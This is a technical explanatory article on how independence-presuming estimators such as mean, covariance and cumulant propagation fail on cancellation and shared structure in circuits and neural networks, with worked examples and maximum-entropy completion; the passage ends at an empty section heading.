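# Exact cancellation and redundant computation in neural networks, and why estimates that presume independence miss them

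## How estimates that presume independence are made

A neural network takes a list of numbers that encodes an image, a sentence or a board position. It multiplies and adds these numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeats this many times to produce an output. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs are good. In some trained networks, one part computes a quantity and a later part subtracts it, or several parts compute the same quantity, or sines and cosines combine so that a trigonometric identity fixes their sum. The output of such a network can be exact even though its intermediate values vary a great deal, so anyone who treats those values as independent will predict far too much variation in the output.

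Researchers usually find a network's average output, or how widely its outputs spread, by running it on many inputs. It is harder to work these out from the weights and a description of the inputs, without running the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has pursued this harder method mainly because a network's behavior on one kind of input may not carry over to another, and because a sample may miss a very rare but disastrous output.

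A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every entry. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each position in the resulting vector is a neuron. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Since layers only add to this vector, a later layer can remove what an earlier one added by adding its negative. At the end, the transformer converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each candidate next word, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

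### The presumption of independence

Sums are easy to estimate. However two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, the average of $X+Y$ is the average of $X$ plus the average of $Y$. Products are harder, because the average of $XY$ depends on whether $X$ and $Y$ tend to be large together, and in a big computation that information is usually too expensive to work out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the guess that people tend to make in this position. If you know of no relation between $X$ and $Y$, estimate

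$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The guess is a default, and anyone who later finds a relation should revise it. They do not claim the idea as their own; they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

Number theorists have long relied on this guess. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Twin primes are pairs $x$ and $x+2$ that are both prime, and it is extremely hard to calculate how often they occur. If you treat the two events as independent, the probability that both numbers are prime is about $1/\ln^2 N$, which gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs up to $N$. Known relations between the events change this estimate. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, while accounting for divisors larger than 2 lowers that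 chance. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

The same steps applied to $x$ and $x+1$ again give an estimate of $N/\ln^2 N$, or about 5,200 pairs for $N$ of one million ($\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 13.82$, and $1{,}000{,}000/13.82^2\approx 5{,}200$). The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues use the failure to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, chance and what they call defeasibility. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would be unsurprising, because the count can vary by chance. Defeasibility is the possibility that someone may notice a relation that overturns the calculation. The method's probabilities cover only chance, which is how it can assign probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring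 primes.

A heuristic estimator is a procedure that would make this kind of reasoning precise. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess. It returns a number even when given no arguments, unlike a proof checker, which establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof. In a small example from ARC, the quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Without any calculation, the sensible guess is $20\times4.5=90$. Learning that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 should raise the guess to 90.5, and learning that the digit for $\sqrt{102}$ is 4 should bring it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, the guess equals the exact sum.

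It is hard to say what a good estimator should do in general. Christiano and colleagues list six properties they would want, including that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates, that irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate, and that the estimate never contradicts a proof given to the estimator. In 2022 they knew of no procedure with all six. They deliberately left out the property that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the estimate for $A+B+C$ is 0. A proof that $A=1$ should raise the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2. Correct information about a network can likewise make an estimate less accurate.

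### A circuit with three inputs

The same kind of error occurs in a boolean circuit, a computation on bits, that Christiano and colleagues describe and that is small enough to check by hand. It has three input bits $z_1,z_2,z_3$, each equal to 1 with probability $1/2$. Their simplest estimator computes one number for each gate, the estimated probability that the gate outputs 1. If a gate's two inputs are 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the estimate is $pq$ for an AND gate, $1-(1-p)(1-q)$ for an OR gate, and $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$ for an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. All three rules presume that the two inputs are independent.

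The last gate of the circuit is an XOR of two AND gates. The rules give each AND gate a probability of 3/8, so the estimate for the output is

$$\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac58+\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac{30}{64}\approx 47\%.$$

The true value is 2/8. The circuit outputs 1 only on the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The following wiring fits all of these figures and shows where the error comes from (worked calculation). Let $A$ be the AND of OR$(z_1,z_2)$ and XOR$(z_1,z_3)$, let $B$ be the AND of OR$(z_2,z_3)$ and the same XOR$(z_1,z_3)$, and let the output be XOR$(A,B)$.

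| $z_1z_2z_3$ | OR$(z_1,z_2)$ | OR$(z_2,z_3)$ | XOR$(z_1,z_3)$ | $A$ | $B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for each AND gate is exactly right, since $A$ is 1 in three rows out of eight and so is $B$, so the whole error comes from the last gate. If $A$ and $B$ were independent, they would both be 1 with probability $9/64$. In the table they are both 1 in two rows out of eight, or $16/64$, because both contain the same XOR gate. The probability that exactly one of them is 1 is $3/8+3/8$ minus twice the probability that both are. With $9/64$ this gives $30/64$, and with $16/64$ it gives $16/64$, or $2/8$. The estimate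 is too high because it does not account for what the two branches have in common, which the final XOR removes.

One way for an estimator to account for the overlap between $A$ and $B$ is to track the joint probability of every pair of gates as well as the probability of each gate.

### Mean propagation and covariance propagation

Neural networks compute with real numbers, so Christiano and colleagues carry the idea over to arithmetic circuits, in which every gate adds or multiplies two earlier values. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians: bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

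Mean propagation passes forward one number per value, its estimated average $\mu$. For a sum gate $x_k=x_a+x_b$, the rule is $\mu_k=\mu_a+\mu_b$, which is exact if the incoming averages are right. For a product gate $x_k=x_ax_b$, the rule is $\mu_k=\mu_a\mu_b$, which presumes that the two inputs are independent. This rule fails when a gate multiplies a value by itself. For example, it estimates the average of $z^2$ as $0\times0=0$, but the true average is 1.

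Covariance propagation also keeps the variance $\sigma_{kk}$ of each value and the covariance $\sigma_{jk}$ of each pair. The covariance is $\mathbb{E}[x_jx_k]-\mathbb{E}[x_j]\mathbb{E}[x_k]$, positive when two values tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. At a sum gate,

$$\mu_k=\mu_a+\mu_b,\qquad \sigma_{jk}=\sigma_{ja}+\sigma_{jb},\qquad \sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{aa}+2\sigma_{ab}+\sigma_{bb}.$$

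At a product gate,

$$\mu_k=\mu_a\mu_b+\sigma_{ab},\qquad \sigma_{jk}=\sigma_{ja}\mu_b+\sigma_{jb}\mu_a,$$

$$\sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{ab}^2+2\sigma_{ab}\mu_a\mu_b+\sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb}+\sigma_{aa}\mu_b^2+\sigma_{bb}\mu_a^2.$$

The sum rules and the product rule for the mean are exact if their inputs are exact. The other two product rules need an assumption, because the covariance of $x_ax_b$ with a third value depends on the joint distribution of all three values, and the estimator tracks only their means and pairwise covariances. Christiano and colleagues assume that the values are jointly Gaussian. Their main justification is that the Gaussian has the maximum entropy of all distributions with given means and covariances, so it adds the least further information.

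The product $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$ illustrates the gain from tracking covariances. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so mean propagation gives 0. But both factors contain $z_2$, so they have a covariance of 1. Covariance propagation adds this to the product of the means and gives the correct average, $0\times1+1=1$.

The Gaussian assumption soon gives wrong estimates, though. Let $y=z^2$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian (worked calculation). The rules correctly give $y$ a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and $y^2$ a mean of $1\times1+2=3$. They then give a covariance of $2\times1+2\times1=4$ between $y$ and $y^2$, so they estimate the mean of $y^3$ as $1\times3+4=7$. The true mean, the sixth moment of a standard Gaussian, is 15. The value $y$ is far from Gaussian because it is never negative and has a long right tail, and its mean and variance do not determine the missing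 8.

### Cumulants

Cumulants are the statistics that hold such facts. The cumulant $\kappa(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ is the part of the joint relation among $n$ variables that no smaller group of them accounts for. One identity defines them all:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2\cdots X_n]=\sum_{\text{partitions }\pi\text{ of }\{1,\dots,n\}}\ \prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa(X_i:i\in S).$$

In words: split the variables into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups within each split, and add up the results. With one variable there is one split and $\kappa(X)=\mathbb{E}[X]$. With two, $\mathbb{E}[XY]=\kappa(X)\kappa(Y)+\kappa(X,Y)$, so the second cumulant is the covariance. With three,

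$$\mathbb{E}[XYZ]=\kappa(X)\kappa(Y)\kappa(Z)+\kappa(X,Y)\kappa(Z)+\kappa(X,Z)\kappa(Y)+\kappa(Y,Z)\kappa(X)+\kappa(X,Y,Z).$$

For $y=z^2$ the first three cumulants are 1, 2 and 8, and the identity gives $1+3\times2+8=15$. Covariance propagation lost the 8, which is the third cumulant.

Gaussian variables have no nonzero cumulants beyond the second. Treating three values as jointly Gaussian therefore sets their third cumulant to zero, just as treating two values as uncorrelated sets their second cumulant to zero. Christiano and colleagues generalise the presumption of independence in this way, by assuming that there is no $n$-way interaction unless there is reason to think otherwise.

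Cumulant propagation turns that assumption into a procedure. It carries a chosen list of cumulants through the circuit and sets all the others to zero. Sum gates remain simple, because cumulants add in each position. At a product gate, with $R$ standing for the other values in the cumulant, the exact rule is

$$\kappa(x_ax_b,R)=\kappa(x_a,x_b,R)+\sum_{S\subseteq R}\kappa(x_a,S)\,\kappa(x_b,R\setminus S).$$

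If $R$ is empty, this is the product rule for the mean. If $R$ is a single value $x_j$ and the third cumulant is set to zero, it is the product rule for the covariance. If the third cumulant is kept, the covariance of $y$ with $y^2$ becomes $8+2+2=12$, and the estimated mean of $y^3$ is $3+12=15$, which is correct.

A circuit with $m$ values has about $m^2$ pairs and $m^3$ triples, so nobody can track every high-order cumulant through a large network. Christiano and colleagues therefore have their estimator take lists of the cumulants worth tracking as its arguments. An incomplete list can produce a negative estimate for a variance, which is one reason they regard their own procedure as inadequate.

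### What sampling leaves unexplained

A simpler alternative is to run the computation on random inputs. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always does. Christiano and colleagues grant that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because an overlooked relation can't spoil it. Sampling is also the obvious way to check a deductive estimate. Running the three-input circuit on all eight of its inputs shows that 30/64 is wrong.

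To see why the estimate that presumes independence is wrong, somebody has to look inside the circuit and find the gate that both branches share, because the eight outputs do not show it. Christiano and colleagues make the point with a circuit scrambled cryptographically so that nobody can understand how it works. Sampling is exactly as accurate on the scrambled circuit as on the original, so it cannot depend on such an understanding. The difference between the two methods is not randomness either, since sampling could use a fixed list of inputs that merely looks random and give an equally good estimate, with no more explanation of the result.

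In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4, though the natural guess is an even split. Anyone with a table of primes could measure the error in that guess, but as far as Christiano and colleagues know, the heuristic explanation went unrecognised for many decades. Powers of primes, including the primes themselves, ought to split evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves have to leave remainder 3 more often.

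In practice, sampling is weakest for very small probabilities. Distinguishing an event of probability $2^{-256}$ from one of probability $2^{-512}$ would take about $2^{256}$ samples, but a deductive argument can sometimes do it in a few lines.

### Where the approach works: wide random networks

For some years it was unclear whether these methods could compete with sampling on a neural network of realistic size, but they now do for one class of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained MLPs whose weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, the number of neurons in a layer. The inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The procedure uses a particular network's weights to estimate the average of each output over these inputs.

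Each layer calls for two steps. The matrix step is exact: if the activations have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, multiplication by the weight matrix $W$ gives mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. The ReLU step needs an approximation, and the version that stops at covariances treats the incoming values as Gaussian. The new mean and variance of each neuron then follow from one-dimensional integrals with exact solutions. With an incoming mean of 0 and variance of 1, for instance, the average after ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. To get the covariance between two different neurons, the procedure multiplies the old covariance by two factors, one for each neuron. For ReLU each factor is simply the probability that the neuron's incoming value is positive. Higher-order versions carry third and fourth cumulants along as well. (Even the simplest version, which Wu and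 colleagues also call mean propagation, tracks the average variance in each layer, so it is less crude than the 2022 procedure of the same name.)

For networks with 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling across amounts of computation that span seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they reach the same mean squared error with fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues ran every network on $2^{34}$ inputs, about 17 billion, to get the correct values for comparison. The lead is larger for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3. Sampling with 5,695 runs is useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for events a hundred times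 rarer than that.

The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It is around a factor of 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with 4, and with 8 the fourth-order version does worse than sampling. Estimation errors build up from layer to layer, which does not happen with sampling. The method also does poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can even make the estimates worse. It often takes longer to run than sampling because the code is not optimised. Wu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed depth the method needs a factor of $n$ less time than sampling to reach a sufficiently small error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and so excludes ReLU, though they expect it to extend.

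The method works because random weights keep high-order relations small. A neuron's incoming value is a weighted sum of $n$ activations, $Z_i=\sum_jW_{ij}X_j$, with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt n$ and random sign. Sums of many small unrelated terms come out close to Gaussian; this is the central limit theorem. The rates are easy to see if one pretends that the activations $X_j$ are independent with cumulants of ordinary size (worked calculation, constants left out):

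- The covariance of two different neurons is a sum of $n$ terms $W_{1j}W_{2j}$, each of size $1/n$ and random sign. Such a sum grows like $\sqrt n$, so the covariance is about $\sqrt n/n=1/\sqrt n$.
- The third cumulant of one neuron is a sum of $n$ terms $W_{ij}^3$, each of size $n^{-3/2}$ and random sign, so it is about $\sqrt n\cdot n^{-3/2}=1/n$.
- The fourth cumulant of one neuron has terms $W_{ij}^4$ of size $n^{-2}$. They are all positive and cannot offset one another, but their sum is still only about $n\cdot n^{-2}=1/n$.

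At width 256, these sizes are roughly 1/16 for the covariance and 1/256 for the two cumulants, compared with a variance of order 1. Wu and colleagues prove the general pattern without assuming independence. The mean squared error of an estimator that tracks cumulants up to order $K$ shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

A neuron's relation to itself does not shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the two adjustments their procedure makes for repeated neurons, its error stopped falling as the networks grew wider, and it no longer matched sampling. If two neurons had identical incoming weights, the terms $W_{1j}W_{2j}$ would all become squares, and the covariance would rise from about $1/\sqrt n$ to order 1 (worked calculation). Training can produce such a match, though independent random draws practically never do. ARC suspects that an estimator for trained networks will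 need some form of advice about which higher-order relations to track.

### When structure is invisible

In a second version of the three-input circuit, $A$ and $B$ have the same kinds of gates as before, but each has its own XOR gate and its own three input bits. Every gate before the last outputs 1 with the same probability as before, which is 3/4 for the ORs, 1/2 for the XORs and 3/8 for the ANDs. But the new circuit outputs 1 with probability exactly 30/64, and the old one with probability 2/8. An estimator that passes forward only single-gate probabilities must return the same number for both circuits, so it must be wrong about at least one.

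Structure in a computation is invisible to an estimator if it changes the true answer without changing any statistic the estimator tracks. Whether structure is invisible therefore depends on which statistics the estimator tracks. For example, the shared gate is invisible to an estimator that tracks only single-gate probabilities, but visible to one that also tracks probabilities for pairs of gates.

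Tracking a longer list of statistics catches more dependences, but any finite list still misses some. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Z$ be either a third independent flip or the product $XY$ (worked calculation). In both cases every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0, so covariance propagation starts from the same numbers. But the average of $XYZ$ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, because there $XYZ=X^2Y^2=1$ on every input. The third cumulant distinguishes these two cases, but the same problem recurs at higher orders. If there are $n$ such values and the last is the product of all the others, which are independent flips, then any $n-1$ of the values are still independent, and no cumulant involving fewer than all $n$ of them reveals the relation.

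## What happens to the estimate when a quantity is computed and then cancelled

Cancellation is the simplest structure that an estimator can miss. Suppose one part of a network carries a signal $s$ with variance 1. Another component adds an unrelated quantity $c$ with variance 100, and a later component subtracts $c$ again (worked calculation). The output is $s+c-c=s$, so its variance is 1. An estimator that tracks only means and variances cannot represent the fact that the two large contributions are the same number. It adds three variances, and because $-c$ varies exactly as much as $c$, it gets

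$$1+100+100=201.$$

The estimated mean is still right, since means add whether or not the values are related. The error in the variance affects the mean at the next nonlinear step. For a Gaussian value with mean 0, the average after a ReLU is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The estimator gives $\sqrt{201}/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx5.66$, but the true average is 0.40. The relative error is larger for rare events. The true probability that the output exceeds 3 is about 0.13%, but the estimate is 42%, roughly 300 times too high.

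The later component may remove only a share $f$ of $c$. The true variance is then $1+100(1-f)^2$, and the estimate is $1+100+100f^2$.

| Share of $c$ removed | Estimated variance | True variance | Estimated mean after ReLU | True mean after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 101 | 101 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| 50% | 126 | 26 | 4.48 | 2.03 |
| 90% | 182 | 2 | 5.38 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 201 | 1 | 5.66 | 0.40 |

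The estimate moves in the wrong direction: the more of $c$ the later component removes, the more variance the estimator adds.

Including the covariance between $c$ and $-c$ corrects these estimates. This covariance is $-100$ and counts twice in the variance of the sum, so the estimate becomes $201-200=1$. With 90% removal, the covariance is $-90$ and the estimate becomes $182-180=2$. The covariance has to be almost exact, though. A 1% error that makes it $-99$ gives an estimated variance of 3, three times the true value. An error of the same size in the other direction, to $-101$, gives $-1$, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

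### The same fault in digital circuits and interval arithmetic

Chip engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They want to know how often each wire in a digital circuit carries a 1 when the inputs are random, because this signal probability matters for testing chips and estimating their power use. The method that gave 30/64 for the three-input circuit takes little computation, but it fails wherever a wire branches and the branches meet again at a later gate, which engineers call reconvergent fan-out. The smallest example is an AND gate whose inputs are $x$ and NOT $x$. Its output is never 1, but treating the inputs as independent gives a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.

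Methods that capture these dependences exactly are practical only for fairly small circuits. One alternative is to cut some branches so that no paths rejoin. Markowsky (1987), in *Bounding Signal Probabilities in Combinational Circuits*, proved that an existing algorithm for choosing the cuts produces such a circuit, and that engineers can use this circuit to estimate the signal probabilities of the original. In the AND example, if you cut the NOT branch and let its probability be anything from 0 to 1, the gate's probability lies between 0 and $\tfrac12$ (worked calculation), which is a wide range but contains the true value.

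Interval arithmetic controls rounding and measurement errors by carrying a lower and an upper bound for every value. If $x$ lies between 2 and 5, the subtraction rule puts $x-x$ between $-3$ and 3, because it pairs the lowest possible $x$ with the highest. These bounds are too wide, but they always contain the true answer. By contrast, a variance estimate that presumes independence can be too low. If the later component in the earlier example adds $c$ a second time instead of cancelling it, the true variance is $1+400=401$, but the estimate is still 201.

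Affine arithmetic evaluates $x-x$ correctly by giving each source of uncertainty its own symbol. It writes $x$ as $3.5+1.5\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between $-1$ and 1, so subtracting $x$ from itself leaves exactly 0. Sums and differences keep this form, but a product of two such expressions contains products of the $\varepsilon$s. The method bounds these terms and treats them as a new source of uncertainty, which can discard the relationship between one product and another. Covariance propagation can also lose such relationships when quantities are multiplied.

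### An identity that covariances miss

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let a circuit compute

$$(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2-2ab,$$

which is 0 for every $a$ and $b$. Write $u$ for $a+b$. Covariance propagation, with the rules from the previous section, gives the following (worked calculation):

| Term | Estimated mean | Estimated variance | Estimated covariance with $u^2$ | True covariance with $u^2$ |
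|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| $-a^2$ | $-1$ | 2 | 0 | $-2$ |
| $-b^2$ | $-1$ | 2 | 0 | $-2$ |
| $-2ab$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | $-4$ |

The estimated means and variances of the four terms are all correct, and so is the estimated mean of the output, $2-1-1-0=0$. But the estimated variance of the output is $8+2+2+4=16$, which gives a standard deviation of 4 for a quantity that is always 0. After a ReLU, the estimated mean is 1.60, while the true mean is 0.

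The zeros arise because every term in the covariance rule for products contains the mean of one of the factors, and $a$, $b$ and $u$ all have mean 0. The rule also assumes jointly Gaussian values, and a square such as $u^2$ isn't Gaussian. The variance rule only needs the two factors to be Gaussian, which they are. So covariance propagation computes each product's variance correctly but sets the covariance between different products to zero.

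Three third-order cumulants supply what is missing. When the factors have mean 0, the covariance of $u^2$ with any value $x$ is the third cumulant $\kappa(u,u,x)$. The product rule for cumulants then gives

$$\kappa(u,u,a^2)=2\,\kappa(u,a)^2=2,\qquad \kappa(u,u,b^2)=2\,\kappa(u,b)^2=2,$$

$$\kappa(u,u,ab)=2\,\kappa(u,a)\,\kappa(u,b)=2.$$

With the signs and the factor of 2 in front of $ab$, the variance of the output becomes

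$$16-2\cdot2-2\cdot2-2\cdot2\cdot2=0.$$

The covariances among $a^2$, $b^2$ and $ab$ really are zero, so nothing else needs correcting. Even in this tiny circuit, the seven values $a$, $b$, $u$, $u^2$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $ab$ have 84 third-order cumulants, counting those that repeat a value, and an estimator that keeps the variance rule needs only three of them.

Covariance propagation captures part of such a relation. If $a$ and $b$ have mean 10 instead of 0, the variances of the four terms add up to 4,816, but covariance propagation still gives 16 (worked calculation). Near 10 the squares are nearly linear, and covariances capture linear relations exactly, so the remaining 16 comes from the curvature.

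### When the estimator tracks only some covariances

In a large network, even computing all the covariances may take too long, so an estimator might track only the pairs that seem important. Christiano and colleagues study this in a purely linear setting, where one matrix turns $m$ independent Gaussian inputs into $m$ intermediate values, a second matrix turns those into $m$ outputs, and the goal is to find each output's variance. Each variance is a sum of $m^3$ products. Computing the variances exactly takes several multiplications of full matrices, but tracking only about $m$ of the covariances between intermediate values reduces the work to about $m^2$ steps. In some cases this loses very little. If each row of the first matrix is a slightly rotated copy of the row before it, the covariances shrink exponentially with distance, and the pairs near the diagonal account for most of the total.

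The saving can also produce nonsense. Take five intermediate values $y_1,\dots,y_5$, each with variance 1, and let neighbours have a covariance of 0.9. The estimator doesn't track any other pair, so it sets the remaining covariances to zero. For the output $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4+y_5$ it gets

$$5-2\times4\times0.9=-2.2.$$

No variance can be negative, and the problem gets worse with more terms. For 100 alternating terms the same formula gives $-78.2$ (worked calculation).

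A smaller case from the same work makes the cause easier to see. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have variance 1, let $Y$ have a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others, and let the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ be unknown. Then $X-2Y+Z$ has variance $-1.2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. Setting the unknown covariance to zero by default makes this variance negative, because zero contradicts the covariances that the estimator already has. $X$ is $0.9Y$ plus a remainder of variance 0.19 that is uncorrelated with $Y$, and $Z$ has the same form (worked calculation). The shared $0.9Y$ contributes 0.81 to the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, and the two remainders can add or subtract at most 0.19, so the covariance must lie between 0.62 and 1.

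Tracking only some covariances can give a better or worse estimate than tracking none. For the five-term sum, ignoring every covariance gives a variance of 5, and tracking only those between neighbours gives $-2.2$. If the covariances decay as $0.9^k$ with distance $k$, the true variance is about 1.06, so $-2.2$ is slightly closer. But suppose $y_1$, $y_3$ and $y_5$ are copies of one value, and $y_2$ and $y_4$ are copies of another, with every neighbouring covariance still 0.9. The output is then three times the first value minus twice the second, and its variance is $9+4-12\times0.9=2.2$ (worked calculation). In this case, the estimate that ignores covariances is off by 2.8, and the one that tracks neighbours is off by 4.4.

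Dropping only the smallest covariances is no protection either. Guillot and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Retaining positive definiteness in thresholded matrices*, give this example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3&-3\\3&4&-1\\-3&-1&4\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}4&3&-3\\3&4&0\\-3&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the right is not a valid covariance matrix, although the one on the left is. If the three values are $P$, $Q$ and $R$, the combination $4P-3Q+3R$ has a variance of 10 under the left matrix and $-8$ under the right one (worked calculation), and a variance cannot be negative. Guillot and Rajaratnam prove that this can happen for nearly every choice of which pairs to track. Setting the untracked covariances to zero is guaranteed to leave a valid matrix only if the values divide into separate groups, with every pair inside a group tracked and no pair across groups tracked. For a particular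 matrix, any of the covariances can be set to zero if each variance exceeds the sum of the absolute covariances in its row. That condition fails under strong cancellation, which needs covariances about as large as the variances.

The obvious patch is to replace a negative variance with zero, which Christiano and colleagues call "highly unsatisfying". For the five-term sum, an estimate of zero implies that the untracked covariances contribute exactly $+2.2$, which there is no reason to believe. It also discards the information used to compute the original estimate. In later steps, the estimator would treat the output as a constant and assign zero probability to any value above 3. If the true variance is 1.06 and the output is Gaussian, such values occur about once in 570 runs (worked calculation).

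Clipping also breaks the rule that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. With $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ as before, it is always true that

$$(X-2Y+Z)^2+(X+2Y+Z)^2=2(X+Z)^2+8Y^2.$$

Before clipping, the estimated averages on the left are $-1.2$ and 13.2, so both sides come to 12. Clipping raises the left side to 13.2 and leaves the right side at 12 (worked calculation). The opposite fix, discarding the covariances whenever they cause trouble, returns the five-term estimate to 5. Christiano and colleagues object to this too, because an estimator that may ignore inconvenient evidence could ignore nearly all of it.

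### Filling the gaps by maximum entropy

A better default is to choose, among all the distributions that agree with the tracked covariances, the one with the most entropy. For $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}=0.81,$$

and $X-2Y+Z$ gets a variance of 0.42. In terms of the remainders, the guess is that they are unrelated. The presumption of independence survives, but it now applies to what is left of $X$ and $Z$ once $Y$ has explained its share. Tao's 2012 post on the basic rule has a version of this too: if a known relation links some events, treat them as independent once you have taken that relation into account.

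For the chain of five values, the same reasoning fills in $0.9^k$ for values $k$ steps apart:

$$5+2\left(-4\times0.9+3\times0.81-2\times0.729+0.6561\right)\approx1.06.$$

For 100 terms, the completed estimate is about 5.8 instead of $-78.2$ (worked calculation). It cannot be negative because the filled-in numbers are the covariances of an actual distribution.

The general theory is old and well developed. Uhler (2017), in *Gaussian Graphical Models*, explains that if any valid completion exists, the maximum-entropy one is unique. It is the completion with the largest determinant, which roughly measures the volume the values spread over. Its inverse matrix has a zero at every untracked pair. For Gaussian variables, such a zero means that the two values are independent given all the others, so the remainders of $X$ and $Z$ are a special case. *On the Maximum Entropy Property of the First-Order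 Stable Spline Kernel* (2014) reports that there is a closed formula when the tracked pairs lie in a band around the diagonal, as in the five-term example. Christiano and colleagues note that if the tracked pairs form a tree, the variance of one weighted sum takes only about $m$ steps to compute, but they did not know whether this method extends to other patterns.

Sometimes no valid completion exists. In an example from Uhler, four values of variance 1 form a ring, three neighbouring pairs have a covariance of 0.9, and the fourth pair has $-0.9$. The first and third values would need a covariance of at least 0.62 to fit the pairs on one side of the ring and at most $-0.62$ to fit those on the other (worked calculation). True covariances never conflict like this, but propagated ones might, because the product rule is only an approximation. According to Uhler, a valid completion always exists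 if every ring of four or more tracked pairs also has a tracked pair linking two non-neighbouring values, and each fully tracked group of values is valid by itself.

Higher cumulants are harder to handle, because setting an untracked one to zero can make the estimated average of a square negative. Suppose $X$ has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100 and odd cumulants of zero. If the sixth cumulant is untracked and set to zero, the estimated sixth moment is $15+1500=1515$. But the fourth moment is 103, so by a standard inequality the sixth must be at least $103^2=10{,}609$. The estimated average of $(100X-X^3)^2$ is then $10{,}000-20{,}600+1{,}515=-9{,}085$ (worked calculation). Christiano and colleagues, who give this example, report $-8{,}485$ because they take the fourth moment to be 100.

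Maximum entropy can't be used here because no distribution attains the maximum. A Gaussian with a tiny chance of an enormous value can match the required fourth moment, and as that chance shrinks, the entropy approaches that of a pure Gaussian while the sixth cumulant grows without limit. In other cases, such as six variables where the estimator has the joint distribution of every five, the maximum exists but nobody knows how to compute it quickly. Covariances alone are less of a problem, since tracking every pair leaves no covariance unknown.

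Products of the same inputs add further constraints. For example, the average of $X\cdot X^3$ must equal the average of $X^2\cdot X^2$, so an estimator can't always fill in one entry without changing another. *Hyperbolic distance matrix completion* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the maximum-entropy completion under such constraints need not have zeros in its inverse. The simple rule about independent remainders can then fail.

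Maximum entropy doesn't detect cancellation, even where it works perfectly. If the estimator tracks the variances of $s$, $c$ and $-c$ but no covariances, all three are independent in the maximum-entropy completion, and the answer is 201 again (worked calculation). More generally, whenever the tracked numbers leave room for every combination of the values to vary, the completion with the largest determinant gives every combination a positive variance. The estimate therefore can't include an exact cancellation unless that fact is supplied.

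### Exact, partial and statistical cancellation

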